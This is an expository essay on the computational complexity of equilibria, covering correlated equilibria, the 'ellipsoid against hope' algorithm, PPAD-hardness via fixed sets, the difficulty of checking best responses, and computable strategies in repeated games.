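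Adding a little random noise to the payoffs does not make the hard games easy. If every payoff changes by at most δ, an exact equilibrium of the changed game is a 2δ-equilibrium of the original, and Chen, Deng and Teng showed that finding such approximate equilibria is itself PPAD-hard for small δ. Random games are also not a good model of real ones, because real payoffs have structure, which can make a game harder or easier.

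If PPAD is as hard as it looks, Jain's argument shows that players do not reach a Nash equilibrium in every game they face. It does not show whether they reach one in a particular market. Anyone who predicts equilibrium in a large game needs a reason to think that an equilibrium of that game is easy to find, such as a fast algorithm for games of its kind.

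## Is a correlated equilibrium easier to find?

A fast algorithm for finding correlated equilibria has long existed, because the obedience conditions are linear inequalities and computers can solve very large systems of those. Correlated equilibria were therefore thought to be easy to compute, and Nash equilibria hard. This is true when each player has few actions, but a result from October 2026 shows that it can be false when a strategy is itself complicated, such as a way of dividing traffic among the roads of a city.

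### The linear program for Chicken

A linear program asks for the numbers that make a weighted sum as large as possible while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. In Chicken the unknowns are the mediator's probabilities: $a$ for both drivers swerving, $b$ for only Row swerving, $c$ for only Column swerving, and $d$ for a crash. To get the highest total payoff, the mediator solves

$$\text{maximise } 12a+9b+9c\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\le 2b,\quad a\le 2c,\quad 2d\le b,\quad 2d\le c,$$

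where the probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to 1. The inequalities with $a$ in them make a driver obey when told to swerve, and the ones with $d$ make a driver obey when told to dare.

Because the probabilities sum to 1, the total payoff equals $9+3a-9d$, so the mediator wants $a$ to be large and $d$ to be zero. Adding the two inequalities for $a$ and halving gives $a\le b+c$. Since $b+c=1-a-d$, it follows that $a$ is at most 1/2 and the total is at most 10.5. The earlier distribution with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, which pays each driver 5.25, reaches that total. (The worst correlated equilibrium has probabilities 0, 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Its total is only 7.2, lower than that of any Nash equilibrium of the game.)

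The proof that 10.5 is the maximum came from adding up constraints. For every linear program that has a best solution, some weighted sum of the constraints similarly proves that no other solution is better. The weights solve another linear program, called the dual, which has one unknown for each constraint of the original.

The linear inequalities also make the set of correlated equilibria convex, meaning that any mixture of two correlated equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium. Tossing a coin to choose between Chicken's two pure equilibria, as a traffic light does, is therefore a correlated equilibrium. Averaging the players' strategies across two Nash equilibria need not give another Nash equilibrium. If each driver in Chicken averages their own strategies from the two pure equilibria, each swerves half the time, and either would then do better to swerve for certain.

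Several algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, so if the input is a full payoff table, even the best correlated equilibrium is easy to find for any number of players.

### Games with many players

The linear program has one unknown for each action profile in the full table, so with fifty players and two actions each, it has more than $10^{15}$ unknowns. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, found a way to avoid this problem for most of the succinct games that people had studied.

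Their algorithm works on a dual program with one unknown for each ordered pair of each player's actions, which is only 100 unknowns for the fifty players. Each unknown can be read as the rate at which a player switches from one action to another. A solution would be a set of rates that makes the total gain from switching positive at every one of the $10^{15}$ profiles.

No switching rates make the gain positive at every profile. Suppose a driver in Chicken switches from Swerve to Dare at rate 1 and back at rate 3. If the driver swerves with probability 3/4, switches in the two directions balance ($\tfrac34\times1=\tfrac14\times3$) and leave the probabilities unchanged. If every player randomises independently in balanced proportions like these, switching has no effect on average. The average gain is then zero, so the gain can't be positive at every profile. By duality, every game has a correlated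 equilibrium, and this proof doesn't use Brouwer's theorem.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden use the ellipsoid method to turn the proof into an algorithm. The method keeps track of an ellipsoid, or stretched ball, that would have to contain any solution. It tests the centre, finds an inequality that the centre violates, discards the half on the wrong side and wraps a smaller ellipsoid round the rest. They call their algorithm "ellipsoid against hope" because they run it on the dual knowing that the dual has no solution. At each step, the balanced proportions for the current rates give the violated inequality.

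After polynomially many steps the region is too small to contain a solution. By then the algorithm has collected a short list of independent randomisations whose inequalities together rule out every solution. By duality, some weighted mixture of these randomisations is a correlated equilibrium, and a small linear program finds the weights. The mediator can carry out this equilibrium by using the weights to draw one randomisation from the list, then drawing each player's action from it separately.

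The algorithm needs the game to meet two conditions:

- Someone can compute a player's expected payoff in polynomial time when all the players randomise independently.
- The number of actions per player is at most polynomial in the length of the game's description.

Expected payoffs are often easier to compute than they look. Suppose fifty drivers each choose one of two roads, and a road's travel time depends only on how many drivers take it. A driver can compute the expected travel time on a road by adding the other drivers one at a time and updating the probabilities that 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 49 of them take it. This avoids going through the $2^{49}$ combinations of their choices.

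Papadimitriou and Roughgarden could not do this for games in which a player plays a separate two-player game against each opponent and receives only the highest payoff. *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* (Dai, 2025) showed that these games also meet the condition. Once the player's own action is fixed, the opponents' choices are independent, so the chance that every payoff stays below some level is a product of separate chances. The method does not apply to games whose payoffs come from an arbitrary circuit, because computing the expectation for them is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

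The original algorithm also had a flaw in its arithmetic. In *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm*, Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2010) gave a three-player game on which it can fail, because the only correlated equilibrium of the kind it looks for has irrational probabilities. They fixed the algorithm for ε-equilibria, with a running time that grows with the number of digits of accuracy rather than with 1/ε.

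Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010) then made the computation exact in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*. At each step they replace the independent randomisation with a single action profile, choosing the players' actions one after another so that the inequality stays violated. This produces an exact equilibrium that gives positive probability to only a short list of profiles. A short list is always enough. For example, in any game with fifty players and two actions each, some correlated equilibrium uses at most 101 of the roughly $10^{15}$ profiles.

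### Finding a good equilibrium

Finding the best correlated equilibrium was as easy as finding any in Chicken, but it is usually harder in succinct games. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden show this with a game built from a SAT formula. Each variable has a player who chooses true or false and always gets 0. Each clause has a player who names a variable in the clause and gets 1 if that variable's value makes the clause true.

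It is easy to find an equilibrium of this game. The variable players can choose anything, since nothing affects their payoffs, and each clause player then names a variable whose value satisfies the clause, if there is one. But the total payoff can equal the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, so a fast method for finding the best correlated equilibrium would solve SAT. The ellipsoid argument doesn't provide such a method because the balanced proportions prove only that a correlated equilibrium exists. To rule out a better one, the algorithm may have to find the profile with the highest total payoff, which can be NP-hard.

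*Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) proves that even a reasonably good equilibrium is, in general, computationally hard for a mediator to find. The proof starts from a game in which it is NP-hard to tell whether any profile has a total payoff of at least $T$, and changes it so that the $n$ players share the total equally. It then lets each player opt out. A player who opts out alone gets $T/n$, but if several opt out, each of them gets a much smaller amount. In both cases, the remaining players get nothing.

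Everyone opting out is an equilibrium, because a player who came back in would get 0. It is also the worst equilibrium, and with fifty players its total can be as low as a fiftieth of $T$. In any better equilibrium, all the players sometimes stay in together, which they do only if some profile of the original game has a total of at least $T$. So it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with a total even slightly higher than the worst one's. Barman and Ligett prove similar results for correlated equilibria and for approximate equilibria.

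There are exceptions. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden can find the best correlated equilibrium when payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action, or when the players interact along a tree-like network. Barman and Ligett can find one close to the best in games where a player's payoff depends on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as the total output of an industry.

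### When a strategy is itself complicated

The condition that each player has few actions rules out many ordinary games. For example, a driver crossing a street grid of 20 by 20 blocks from one corner to the opposite one can choose among about 138 billion shortest routes. The game still has a short description, because the grid has only 840 street segments. The linear program for such a game has exponentially many unknowns and exponentially many inequalities, so working on the dual doesn't help. In 2008, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden listed finding a correlated equilibrium in these games as an open problem.

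A polytope game is a general form of such a game in which each player chooses a point in a region with flat faces, and each player's payoff is linear in its own choice. For example, the region could be the set of all ways to divide a flow of traffic among the streets of the grid. In *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (October 2026), Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium of a polytope game is PPAD-complete, and so no easier than finding a Nash equilibrium. It was already known to be no harder, since every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium.

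Convexity had been an obstacle to such a proof. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (November 2026), a longer paper by the same team, explains that the known techniques for proving PPAD-hardness do not work for problems whose solutions form a convex set. Those techniques make each solution point to an end of a line, and a mixture of two solutions need not point to either end.

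### Fixed sets

The proof relies on a weaker version of a fixed point, called a fixed set. A fixed set of a map $f$ is a finite, non-empty set of points, each of which is a weighted average of the values $f$ takes on the set. A single fixed point is a fixed set, and so is a cycle, where $f$ maps each point to the next and the last point back to the first.

For an example that is neither, let $f(x)=4x-\tfrac32$ on the interval from 0 to 1, replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. Its fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. It sends 3/8 to 0 and 5/8 to 1. Since 3/8 and 5/8 are both weighted averages of 0 and 1, together they form a fixed set, even though $f$ moves each of them by 3/8.

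Fixed sets turn up in correlated equilibria through the *imitation game*, a simple version of Rubinstein's game between Alice and Bob. Player X chooses a point $x$, player Y chooses a point $y$, and their payoffs are

$$u_X=-\|x-y\|^2,\qquad u_Y=-\|y-f(x)\|^2.$$

As in Rubinstein's game, both players can match their targets exactly only if $x$ is a fixed point. In a pure Nash equilibrium, both players match their targets exactly.

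A correlated equilibrium has to meet a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. A player whose loss is the squared distance to an uncertain point does best to choose the average of the possibilities. So each recommendation to X must be the average of Y's recommendations given what X has heard, and each recommendation to Y must be the average of $f(x)$ given what Y has heard. Together, these conditions imply that each point the mediator recommends to X is a weighted average of values of $f$ at points recommended to X, so the recommendations to X form a fixed set.

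With the map above, the mediator can recommend 3/8 or 5/8 to X and 1/4 or 3/4 to Y. Each player's two options are equally likely, and the recommendations to X and Y are on the same side of 1/2 with probability 3/4. If X hears 5/8, then Y's point is 3/4 with probability 3/4 and 1/4 otherwise, which averages 5/8. If Y hears 3/4, then $f(x)$ is 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, which averages 3/4. Both players obey, although neither of X's recommendations is near a fixed point.

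### One map at several scales

To prove hardness, Anagnostides and his co-authors had to force a fixed set to reveal a fixed point. They use slowed-down versions of the map,

$$f_\alpha(x)=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha f(x),$$

which move each point only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to $f(x)$ and have the same fixed points as $f$.

For a cycle, one slow version is enough. If $\alpha$ is tiny, the points of a short cycle are close together, so by continuity $f(x)-x$ is nearly the same at each of them. These differences add up to zero around the cycle, so each is nearly zero.

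A general fixed set can stay spread out however slow the map is. When $\alpha=0.01$, the example's map sends 5/8 to 0.62875 and 3/8 to 0.37125. The original two points still lie between these images, so they are still a fixed set. But when 5/8 is written as an average of the two images, the weight on its own image rises from 0.625 at full speed to about 0.985.

Several speeds can be combined into one map in more dimensions. Each point of the new map is a list of points of the old one, and the new map applies a different speed to each entry. A fixed set of the new map must use the *same* weights for every entry.

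Suppose the speeds are 1 and 0.01, and a fixed set consists of two lists whose entries lie symmetrically about 1/2. If each point puts a weight below 0.985 on its own image, the slow entries must both equal 1/2, which is a fixed point. If the weight is higher, the full-speed entries either equal 1/2 or lie within 0.015 of 0 and 1, which are also fixed points. In both cases, some entry is at or close to a fixed point, and checking each entry will find it.

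The same thing happens for any continuous map. If the weights are held constant, slower speeds bring the points closer together until the argument for cycles applies. The number of speeds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points in the set, so the new map stays small. The team had been studying fixed sets for most of a year when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied the argument that uses several speeds.

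### Limits on support and precision

Let $d$ be the number of coordinates in each player's strategy. For the imitation game, the theorem states that for any fixed power $C$ there is a constant $c$ such that it is PPAD-hard to find an ε-correlated equilibrium with $\varepsilon=d^{-c}$ that uses at most $d^C$ profiles. Any polynomial-time algorithm that lists its answer stays within this limit for some $C$, so the limit restricts the result less than it might seem to. A randomised reduction extends the hardness to algorithms that output a program for drawing recommendations instead of a list. The more profiles such a program can draw, the smaller the error must be for the hardness result to hold.

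Fixed sets are easy to find unless the error must be small compared with the number of points allowed. Applying $f$ a hundred times from any starting point gives a path on which every point except the first is the image of the one before. This path is a fixed set with an error of at most 0.01, in any number of dimensions. Learning algorithms find a correlated equilibrium with any constant error ε in polynomial time, but the number of rounds grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$.

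Part of the result doesn't depend on PPAD being hard. An algorithm that learns about the game only by querying payoffs needs about $2^{d/\log d}$ queries, up to a constant factor in the exponent, to find a correlated equilibrium this short and precise.

The imitation game has squared distances in its payoffs, so it is not yet a polytope game. To make the payoffs linear, the proof gives each player an extra coordinate for every squared term. A few linear inequalities keep this coordinate from falling below the square, and the player's payoff decreases as the coordinate grows. A constant number of extra players, who copy X's point, help to compute $f$.

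For these games, the paper proves PPAD-hardness outright only when ε is exponentially small. The difficulty with larger ε is that a small average error still allows a few coordinates to be badly wrong, and a few wrong gates could spoil the computation of the fixed point. The PCP-for-PPAD theorem removes this difficulty because it allows for a small fraction of wrong gates. Assuming this theorem, the problem is PPAD-hard when ε is one over a fixed power of the game's length.

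### Game trees

Poker and other games with several moves are extensive-form games, which have structure that polytope games in general lack. An extensive-form game is a tree of moves made by players or by chance, and players may not see everything that has happened. A plan specifies what a player will do in every situation they might face, so a player with thirty yes-or-no decisions has about a billion plans. In a *normal-form* correlated equilibrium of such a game, the mediator privately gives each player a plan before play begins.

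Cheval, Horn and colleagues showed in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (November 2026) that finding a normal-form correlated equilibrium is no harder than finding an end of a line, for any number of players who never forget what they have seen and done. Their method first finds a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, which is a problem in PPAD. It then discards most combinations of plans while preserving what each player would gain from every deviation, and solves a linear program for new probabilities on those that remain.

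The new probabilities give an exact equilibrium. On any short list of combinations of plans, the smallest possible gain from deviating is either zero or above a threshold that one can calculate from the game. If an approximate equilibrium on the list keeps the gain below that threshold, the same list must also have an exact equilibrium. For a tree with 100 endpoints, the list needs at most 9,901 combinations.

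Cheval and colleagues also proved a hardness result for two players, but only when the equilibrium must fit within a particular limit on the number of combinations. In their construction, a coin toss decides whether the players play an ordinary two-player game or a version of matching pennies with $m$ labels instead of two sides. In an equilibrium of the matching game, each player's label must be completely unpredictable to the other, which requires at least $m^2$ combinations.

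If the ordinary game has ten actions per player, the construction uses 8,192 labels and allows $8{,}201^2$ combinations, only 0.2% more than the matching game needs. That leaves hardly any room to correlate play in the ordinary game, so the players' strategies there are almost independent and form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

A looser limit lets the mediator correlate the players' strategies, so the argument fails. It is still unknown whether finding a normal-form correlated equilibrium of a game tree is PPAD-hard when the equilibrium's size is not limited. There may still be a polynomial-time algorithm for poker-like games, even if there is none for polytope games.

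Choosing a good equilibrium is much harder here. Deciding whether a game tree has a normal-form correlated equilibrium with a total payoff above a given level is EXPTIME-hard, so the problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

### Who does the computing?

In the standard account, a mediator who knows everyone's payoffs runs these algorithms and gives each player a recommendation. This can save a lot of work, as when an engineer designs a traffic light once and millions of drivers only have to look at its colour. But the mediator still has to do the computation, so Jain's argument about the laptop applies to a mediator as much as to a market. Barman and Ligett point out that a mediator who wants a high total payoff faces the NP-hard problem they study.

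A player who wants to check that obeying the mediator is worthwhile also has to do some computing. If the mediator publishes its distribution as a short list of profiles, a player with two actions can use the list to compare the expected payoffs of obeying and disobeying. Jiang and Leyton-Brown mention this as an advantage of their short lists. For game trees, Cheval and colleagues describe a polynomial-time check that works backwards from the end of the tree, so the player does not have to try every plan.

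Such a check shows that the published distribution is an equilibrium, but not that the mediator is using it. Suppose the mediator in Chicken announces the best correlated equilibrium but secretly recommends mutual swerving 60% of the time and each outcome in which only one driver swerves 20% of the time. If the drivers obey, each averages 5.4 instead of 5.25, so even a well-meaning mediator has a reason to cheat. But a driver told to swerve would average 5.25 by daring and 5 by obeying, so the secret distribution is not an equilibrium.

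The driver can't tell this from one recommendation. Over many rounds, the only sign is that the mediator says "swerve" 80% of the time instead of 75%, and after 300 rounds that difference is only about two standard errors. The drivers could avoid the problem by replacing the mediator with a cryptographic protocol, but then they would have to do the computing themselves.

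## Can a player check that a strategy is a best response?

A player who knows the others' strategies only has to check that its own strategy is a best response, which is a smaller task than finding an equilibrium. With a payoff table, this takes a short calculation, but in a succinct game it can be very hard, and in some repeated games no program can do it.

### Payoffs in a table

In Chicken, suppose Column swerves with probability 0.7, and Row wants to check whether swerving with probability 2/3 is a best response. Row's expected payoff is $6(0.7)+2(0.3)=4.8$ from swerving and $7(0.7)+0(0.3)=4.9$ from daring. Daring is better, so a strategy that sometimes swerves is not a best response. The check took four multiplications, two additions and one comparison.

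Under Nash's test, Row has to compare only single actions, not mixtures of them. If each player has $N$ actions, Row needs $N^2$ multiplications, $N(N-1)$ additions and about $N$ comparisons. With 1,000 actions each, that is about two million steps, or two for each entry in Row's payoff table.

### Payoffs from a circuit

Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, asked how hard the check is when a circuit computes the payoffs from the players' actions. A small circuit can describe a game with far too many actions or players for the direct calculation to be practical.

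Suppose first that there are few players but many actions. Schoenebeck and Vadhan's hard example needs only one player, who can either take a payoff of 0 or choose an input to a circuit and receive its output, which is 0 or 1. Taking 0 is a best response exactly when no input makes the circuit output 1. With 100 input bits, there are about $10^{30}$ inputs to rule out. For two players, the check is complete for coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short proof that is quick to verify. Here, the proof is an action with a higher payoff. Allowing the strategy to fall short of a best response by ε doesn't make the check easy for any ε below 1, because the player in the example can gain either 1 or nothing.

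Now suppose that there are many players with two actions each. The difficulty is then in computing the expected payoffs. For example, let one player choose between a certain payoff of 1/2 and a gamble on the output of a circuit, whose inputs are the actions of $n$ other players who all toss fair coins. The expected payoff from gambling is the fraction of the $2^n$ possible inputs on which the circuit outputs 1. Gambling is therefore a best response only if this fraction is at least 1/2, and to check that, the player may have to count the inputs on which the circuit outputs 1.

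Theorists use #P for the class of such counting problems, which they generally think much harder than NP. The check is complete for P^#P, which contains whatever a polynomial-time program could solve if it could get instant answers to counting questions. (Completeness here uses a looser kind of reduction, which may consult the solver several times.)

A player who accepts some error can sample instead of counting. The player draws the others' actions at random from their strategies, records how much it would have gained by switching, and averages the results. About 3,700 draws are enough to tell a best response from a strategy that falls short by more than 0.1, with at most a 1% chance of error. The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of opponents.

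If there are many players and some have many actions, the player must search for a better action, and testing each candidate requires counting. Sampling again removes the counting but leaves the search. Schoenebeck and Vadhan's full classification is as follows, where "coarse" means an error no smaller than one over a fixed power of the game's length:

| Game | Exact, or with a tiny error | With a coarse error |
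|---|---|---|
| Two players, many actions | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Many players, two actions each | P^#P-complete | BPP-complete |
| Many players, many actions | coNP^#P-complete | coMA-complete |

BPP contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve using random numbers, with a small chance of error. In coMA, every "no" answer has a short proof that such a program can verify. In coNP^#P, verifying the proof of a "no" answer requires answers to counting questions.

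These results describe the worst-case circuits. If each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours, and a small table lists those payoffs, the check takes polynomial time for any number of players. The check can also be fast when a player has many actions. The driver with 138 billion routes across a street grid can work out the expected delay on each street segment, then find the fastest route with a standard shortest-route program.

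A program with unlimited time could do all of these checks by going through every combination of actions, but only if the number of possible actions is finite.

### Rabin's game

In 1957 the logician Michael Rabin described a game of three moves in which one player can always win, but no program can play the winning strategy. Suppes (1958), in *Review of Rabin, Effective computability of winning strategies*, summarises the rules:

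1. Player I names a whole number $i$.
2. Player II sees $i$ and names a number $j$.
3. Player I sees both and names a number $k$. Player I wins if $g(k)=i+j$, and otherwise Player II wins.

The function $g$ is computable, so anyone can tell who has won. Let $G$ be the set of values that $g$ takes. Rabin chose $g$ so that infinitely many numbers lie outside $G$ but no program can list infinitely many of them.

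For every $i$, some larger number lies outside $G$, and Player II wins by naming the difference between that number and $i$. But no program can always find a winning reply. If one could, we could run it on 1, 2, 3 and so on, add each input to its output, and list infinitely many numbers outside $G$, which no program can do.

For a concrete example, let $G$ contain every number that some program less than half the number's own length can print. Player I then wins by producing such a program for the total, along with its running time so that a referee can check it. Suppose Player II relies on a program to choose $j$. Player I can open with a 1 followed by a million zeros, which takes very few symbols to describe. That description and Player II's program together make a short program that prints the total, so Player I wins. (If Player II's program is very long, Player I adds more zeros.)

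Player II can't reliably check whether a total is safe either. Trying Player I's possible replies one by one will eventually reveal a losing total, but if the total is safe, the search never ends.

In this version, Player II can still win almost every time by tossing coins. If $i$ has fewer than 200 binary digits and Player II adds a random number of up to 200 binary digits, the chance that the total has such a short program is below $10^{-29}$. For other choices of $G$, the numbers outside $G$ are so sparse that every program, even one that tosses coins, has less than an even chance of winning against some opening number.

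### Checking a response to a program

In a repeated game, a short program can specify everything an opponent will ever do. Suppose Row and Column play the prisoner's dilemma forever and care only about their long-run average payoff. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

*Grim trigger* is the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting forever. Suppose Column plays grim trigger but also runs a program $P$, one step per round, and defects forever if $P$ stops. If $P$ never stops, always cooperating is a best response for Row, because Row averages 3 a round and a single defection would lower its long-run average to at most 1. If $P$ stops, always cooperating is not a best response, because Row ends up with 0 a round when it could have had 1. To check the strategy,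 Row must therefore know whether $P$ ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every $P$.

Row doesn't need to know, though, because grim trigger is a best response in both cases. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Row can't always avoid the difficulty this way. For at least one of Column's computable strategies, a best response exists but no program can play any best response.

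### A strategy with no computable best response

The version in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) starts by numbering all programs and running each on its own number. Some stop and output 0 (the "zero" group), some stop and output something else (the "other" group), and some never stop.

No program that always stops can tell "zero" from "other", even if it is allowed to give any answer for programs that never stop. Suppose program $n$ could, answering 1 for "zero" and 0 for "other", and run it on its own number, $n$. If it outputs 0, it belongs to "zero" and should have output 1. If it outputs 1, it belongs to "other" and should have output 0.

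Column's strategy turns this into a series of tests:

1. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. In round $2^t$ Row must cooperate if program $t$ belongs to "zero" and defect if it belongs to "other". If program $t$ never stops, Row may do either.
2. Column cooperates in every round, including the tests, unless it has a reason to punish Row. If Row defects in a round that isn't a test, Column defects forever.
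3. Between rounds, Column runs the programs for all the tests so far, giving them more steps as the game goes on. If a program stops and its output shows that Row failed the test, Column defects forever.

Column never has to wait for a program to stop, so its own strategy is computable. Row can average 3 by passing every test and cooperating in all other rounds. The tests hardly affect the average, since there are only ten in the first 1,024 rounds. If Row fails a test, Column may take a million rounds to notice, but then it defects forever and Row averages at most 1.

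Any program that Row uses must fail some test. If it passed them all, another program could tell "zero" from "other" by simulating the match up to round $2^t$ and looking at Row's action, but no program can tell them apart. The best response therefore averages 3, while every program averages at most 1.

Some computable strategies have no best response of any kind. In another of Dargaj and Simonsen's constructions, Column defects in every round until Row first defects. If Row first defects in round $t$, Column then defects only in rounds divisible by $t+1$. If Row keeps defecting from then on, its average payoff is $(4t+1)/(t+1)$, which is 2.5 for $t=1$, 3.7 for $t=9$ and 3.97 for $t=99$. Row always does better by waiting longer to defect, but it gets 0 if it never defects.

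### Undecidable positions in Magic

*Magic: The Gathering* is a trading card game in which many cards add their own rules. *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) constructs a two-player position in which the cards' automatic effects carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, so no algorithm can predict the outcome of every such game.

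This result is about predicting the winner, not choosing a move. The rules force every move for the rest of the game, so each player has only one strategy left, and it is trivially a best response. *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (Biderman, 2020) compares the position to Conway's Game of Life, a simulation that runs without players.

The result affects optimal play only if a player has a choice whose value depends on whether the machine stops. If a player could either take a guaranteed draw or start the machine and win if it stopped, checking that choice would mean deciding whether the machine stops. Biderman later proved that in some positions where the players do have choices, playing optimally is at least as hard as deciding which statements of arithmetic are true. Both results need particular cards in a particular arrangement, so neither shows that an ordinary game of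 Magic is hard to play well.

### Are the examples contrived?

Ordinary repeated games can have computable strategies with no computable best response. Dargaj and Simonsen proved that, if the players care about long-run averages, such a strategy exists in every repeated two-player game where Row can sometimes earn more than its minmax payoff. The minmax payoff is what Row gets by responding as well as it can to whichever of Column's actions hurts it most. In Chicken it is 2, and Row can earn up to 7, so the result applies. It does not apply to matching pennies, because Row can win the full amount whichever side Column shows. There, Row can compute a best response by simulating Column's program and playing the winning side.

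The strategies are harder to defend, because it is unclear why Column would test Row on the behaviour of arbitrary programs. Dargaj and Simonsen reply that their strategy can be part of a Nash equilibrium, so Column loses nothing by using it. But no program can play Row's strategy in that equilibrium. If Row is a program that retaliates, the tests end in permanent mutual defection and Column averages 1, when plain grim trigger could have given it 3. Column therefore has good reason to leave the tests out if it expects to play against a computer.

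If Column's strategy is a finite automaton, a program with a fixed number of memory states, an ordinary program can find a best response for Row that is also an automaton. But Ben-Porath's *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (1990) shows that checking a best response is computationally hard when Row knows only the probabilities of the automata Column might be using. The check takes polynomial time if the number of possible automata is fixed in advance.

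### Discounting and approximate best responses

A long-run average gives no weight to any finite stretch of play, so Column can punish a mistake a million rounds later at full strength. Economists more often assume that players discount the future. With a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1, Row's payoff is

$$(1-\delta)\sum_{r\ge 1}\delta^{\,r-1}u_r,$$

where $u_r$ is its payoff in round $r$.

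Even when players discount future payoffs, a computable strategy may have no exact best response that is computable. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that such strategies exist for many discounted repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Dargaj and Simonsen (2022), in *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response*, found exactly which games have such a strategy for all discount factors above some threshold, when the strategy must also belong to an equilibrium that holds after every possible history.

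An approximate best response to a known program is always computable under discounting. With $\delta=0.9$, Row's payoffs after round 57 are worth less than 0.01 in total. Row can therefore try every sequence of 57 actions against Column's program, play the best one, and then play anything. Its payoff will be within 0.01 of what a best response would earn.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that this standard does not restrict play in the distant future. Row could cooperate forever from round 58 on with a Column who always defects, and still meet it. Nachbar's stronger standard, a *uniform* ε-best response, requires the rest of the strategy to be within ε of optimal after every history that the player thinks possible. Row can meet the stronger standard too, by repeating its search before every round and looking 79 rounds ahead instead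 of 57.

This works only when future payoffs matter little enough. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang constructed a polynomial-time strategy for Column against which Row could average 4, but no program averages more than 2.5. Column plays in phases, each about as long as all the earlier ones combined. In each phase, Column guesses that a particular program, running for a particular number of steps, produced one of Row's earlier actions, and tests that guess. If the guess fits, Column defects for the whole phase.

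Whatever program Row uses, Column will guess it correctly infinitely often. By the end of each such phase, Row has received at most 4 per round in the first half of the rounds played so far and at most 1 per round in the second half, so its average keeps falling back to 2.5 or less. Column forgives Row after each phase, so the loss doesn't come from one early mistake. Fortnow and Whang found similar results for discounted games as $\delta$ approaches 1.

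For a fixed $\delta$, the search always ends, but it may take far too long. Looking 57 rounds ahead means comparing about $10^{17}$ sequences of actions. With $\delta=0.99$, the same accuracy requires 597 rounds and more than $10^{179}$ sequences. Row may find a shortcut if Column's program is simple, but no shortcut works for every program unless P equals NP. For example, Column could defect until Row's moves encode a solution to a given logical formula, so a patient Row would have to solve SAT to find a good response.

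## What if players test only some deviations, or test them with error?

A strategy is a best response only if no deviation improves on it, so checking whether a strategy is a best response can take a long time. Several proposals make this test easier without changing the game. Some let a player check only certain deviations, or only those its own search finds, and others allow for mistakes in comparing actions.

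### Φ-equilibrium

In 2008 Geoffrey Gordon, Amy Greenwald and Casey Marks gave a definition that covers many such tests. Each player $i$ has a set $\Phi_i$ of deviations, and each deviation is a function that turns a recommended strategy into another strategy. A joint distribution $\mu$ over strategy profiles is a Φ-equilibrium if

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu}\,u_i(\varphi(s_i),s_{-i})\ \le\ \mathbb E_{s\sim\mu}\,u_i(s)$$

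for every player $i$ and every $\varphi$ in $\Phi_i$. The left side is what the player would average by applying $\varphi$ to its own recommendation $s_i$ while the others follow theirs.

The resulting equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium if Φ contains every function, and a coarse correlated equilibrium if Φ contains only the constant functions, which ignore the recommendation. A player with three actions has 27 possible deviations, of which three are constant. In the earlier example where the mediator recommends (A, left) or (C, right), none of those three helps the player, but playing B when C is recommended and otherwise following the recommendation does.

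A larger Φ rules out more distributions, but it can make an equilibrium harder to find. When Φ contains every function, finding an equilibrium of a polytope game is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Researchers have therefore looked for the largest Φ that still allows a fast algorithm.

### Between coarse and full correlated equilibrium

A small game tree shows what the intermediate tests leave out. A coin toss sends Row to room 1 or room 2, where Row presses button 0 or button 1. Column also presses one of these buttons, without knowing which room Row is in. In room 1, Row gets a payoff of 1 if they press the same button. In room 2, Row gets nothing whichever buttons they press. Column's payoff is always the same.

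Row's plan is a pair of buttons $(x_1,x_2)$, one for each room. The mediator picks both at random and tells Column to press $x_2$. Row matches Column half the time in room 1 if it obeys. But if Row hears its whole plan in advance, it can press $x_2$ in room 1 and match Column every time, so the mediator's scheme is not a correlated equilibrium.

In 2008, Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed the *extensive-form correlated equilibrium* to avoid this problem. The mediator reveals each recommendation only when the player reaches the decision it concerns, and stops advising a player who disobeys. In room 1, Row now hears only $x_1$, which carries no information about Column's button, so Row has no reason to disobey. To deviate, a player chooses where to stop obeying and how to play from then on, and can find the best deviation by working backwards through the tree. Wan Huang and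 von Stengel adapted the "ellipsoid against hope" algorithm to compute exact equilibria of this kind in polynomial time.

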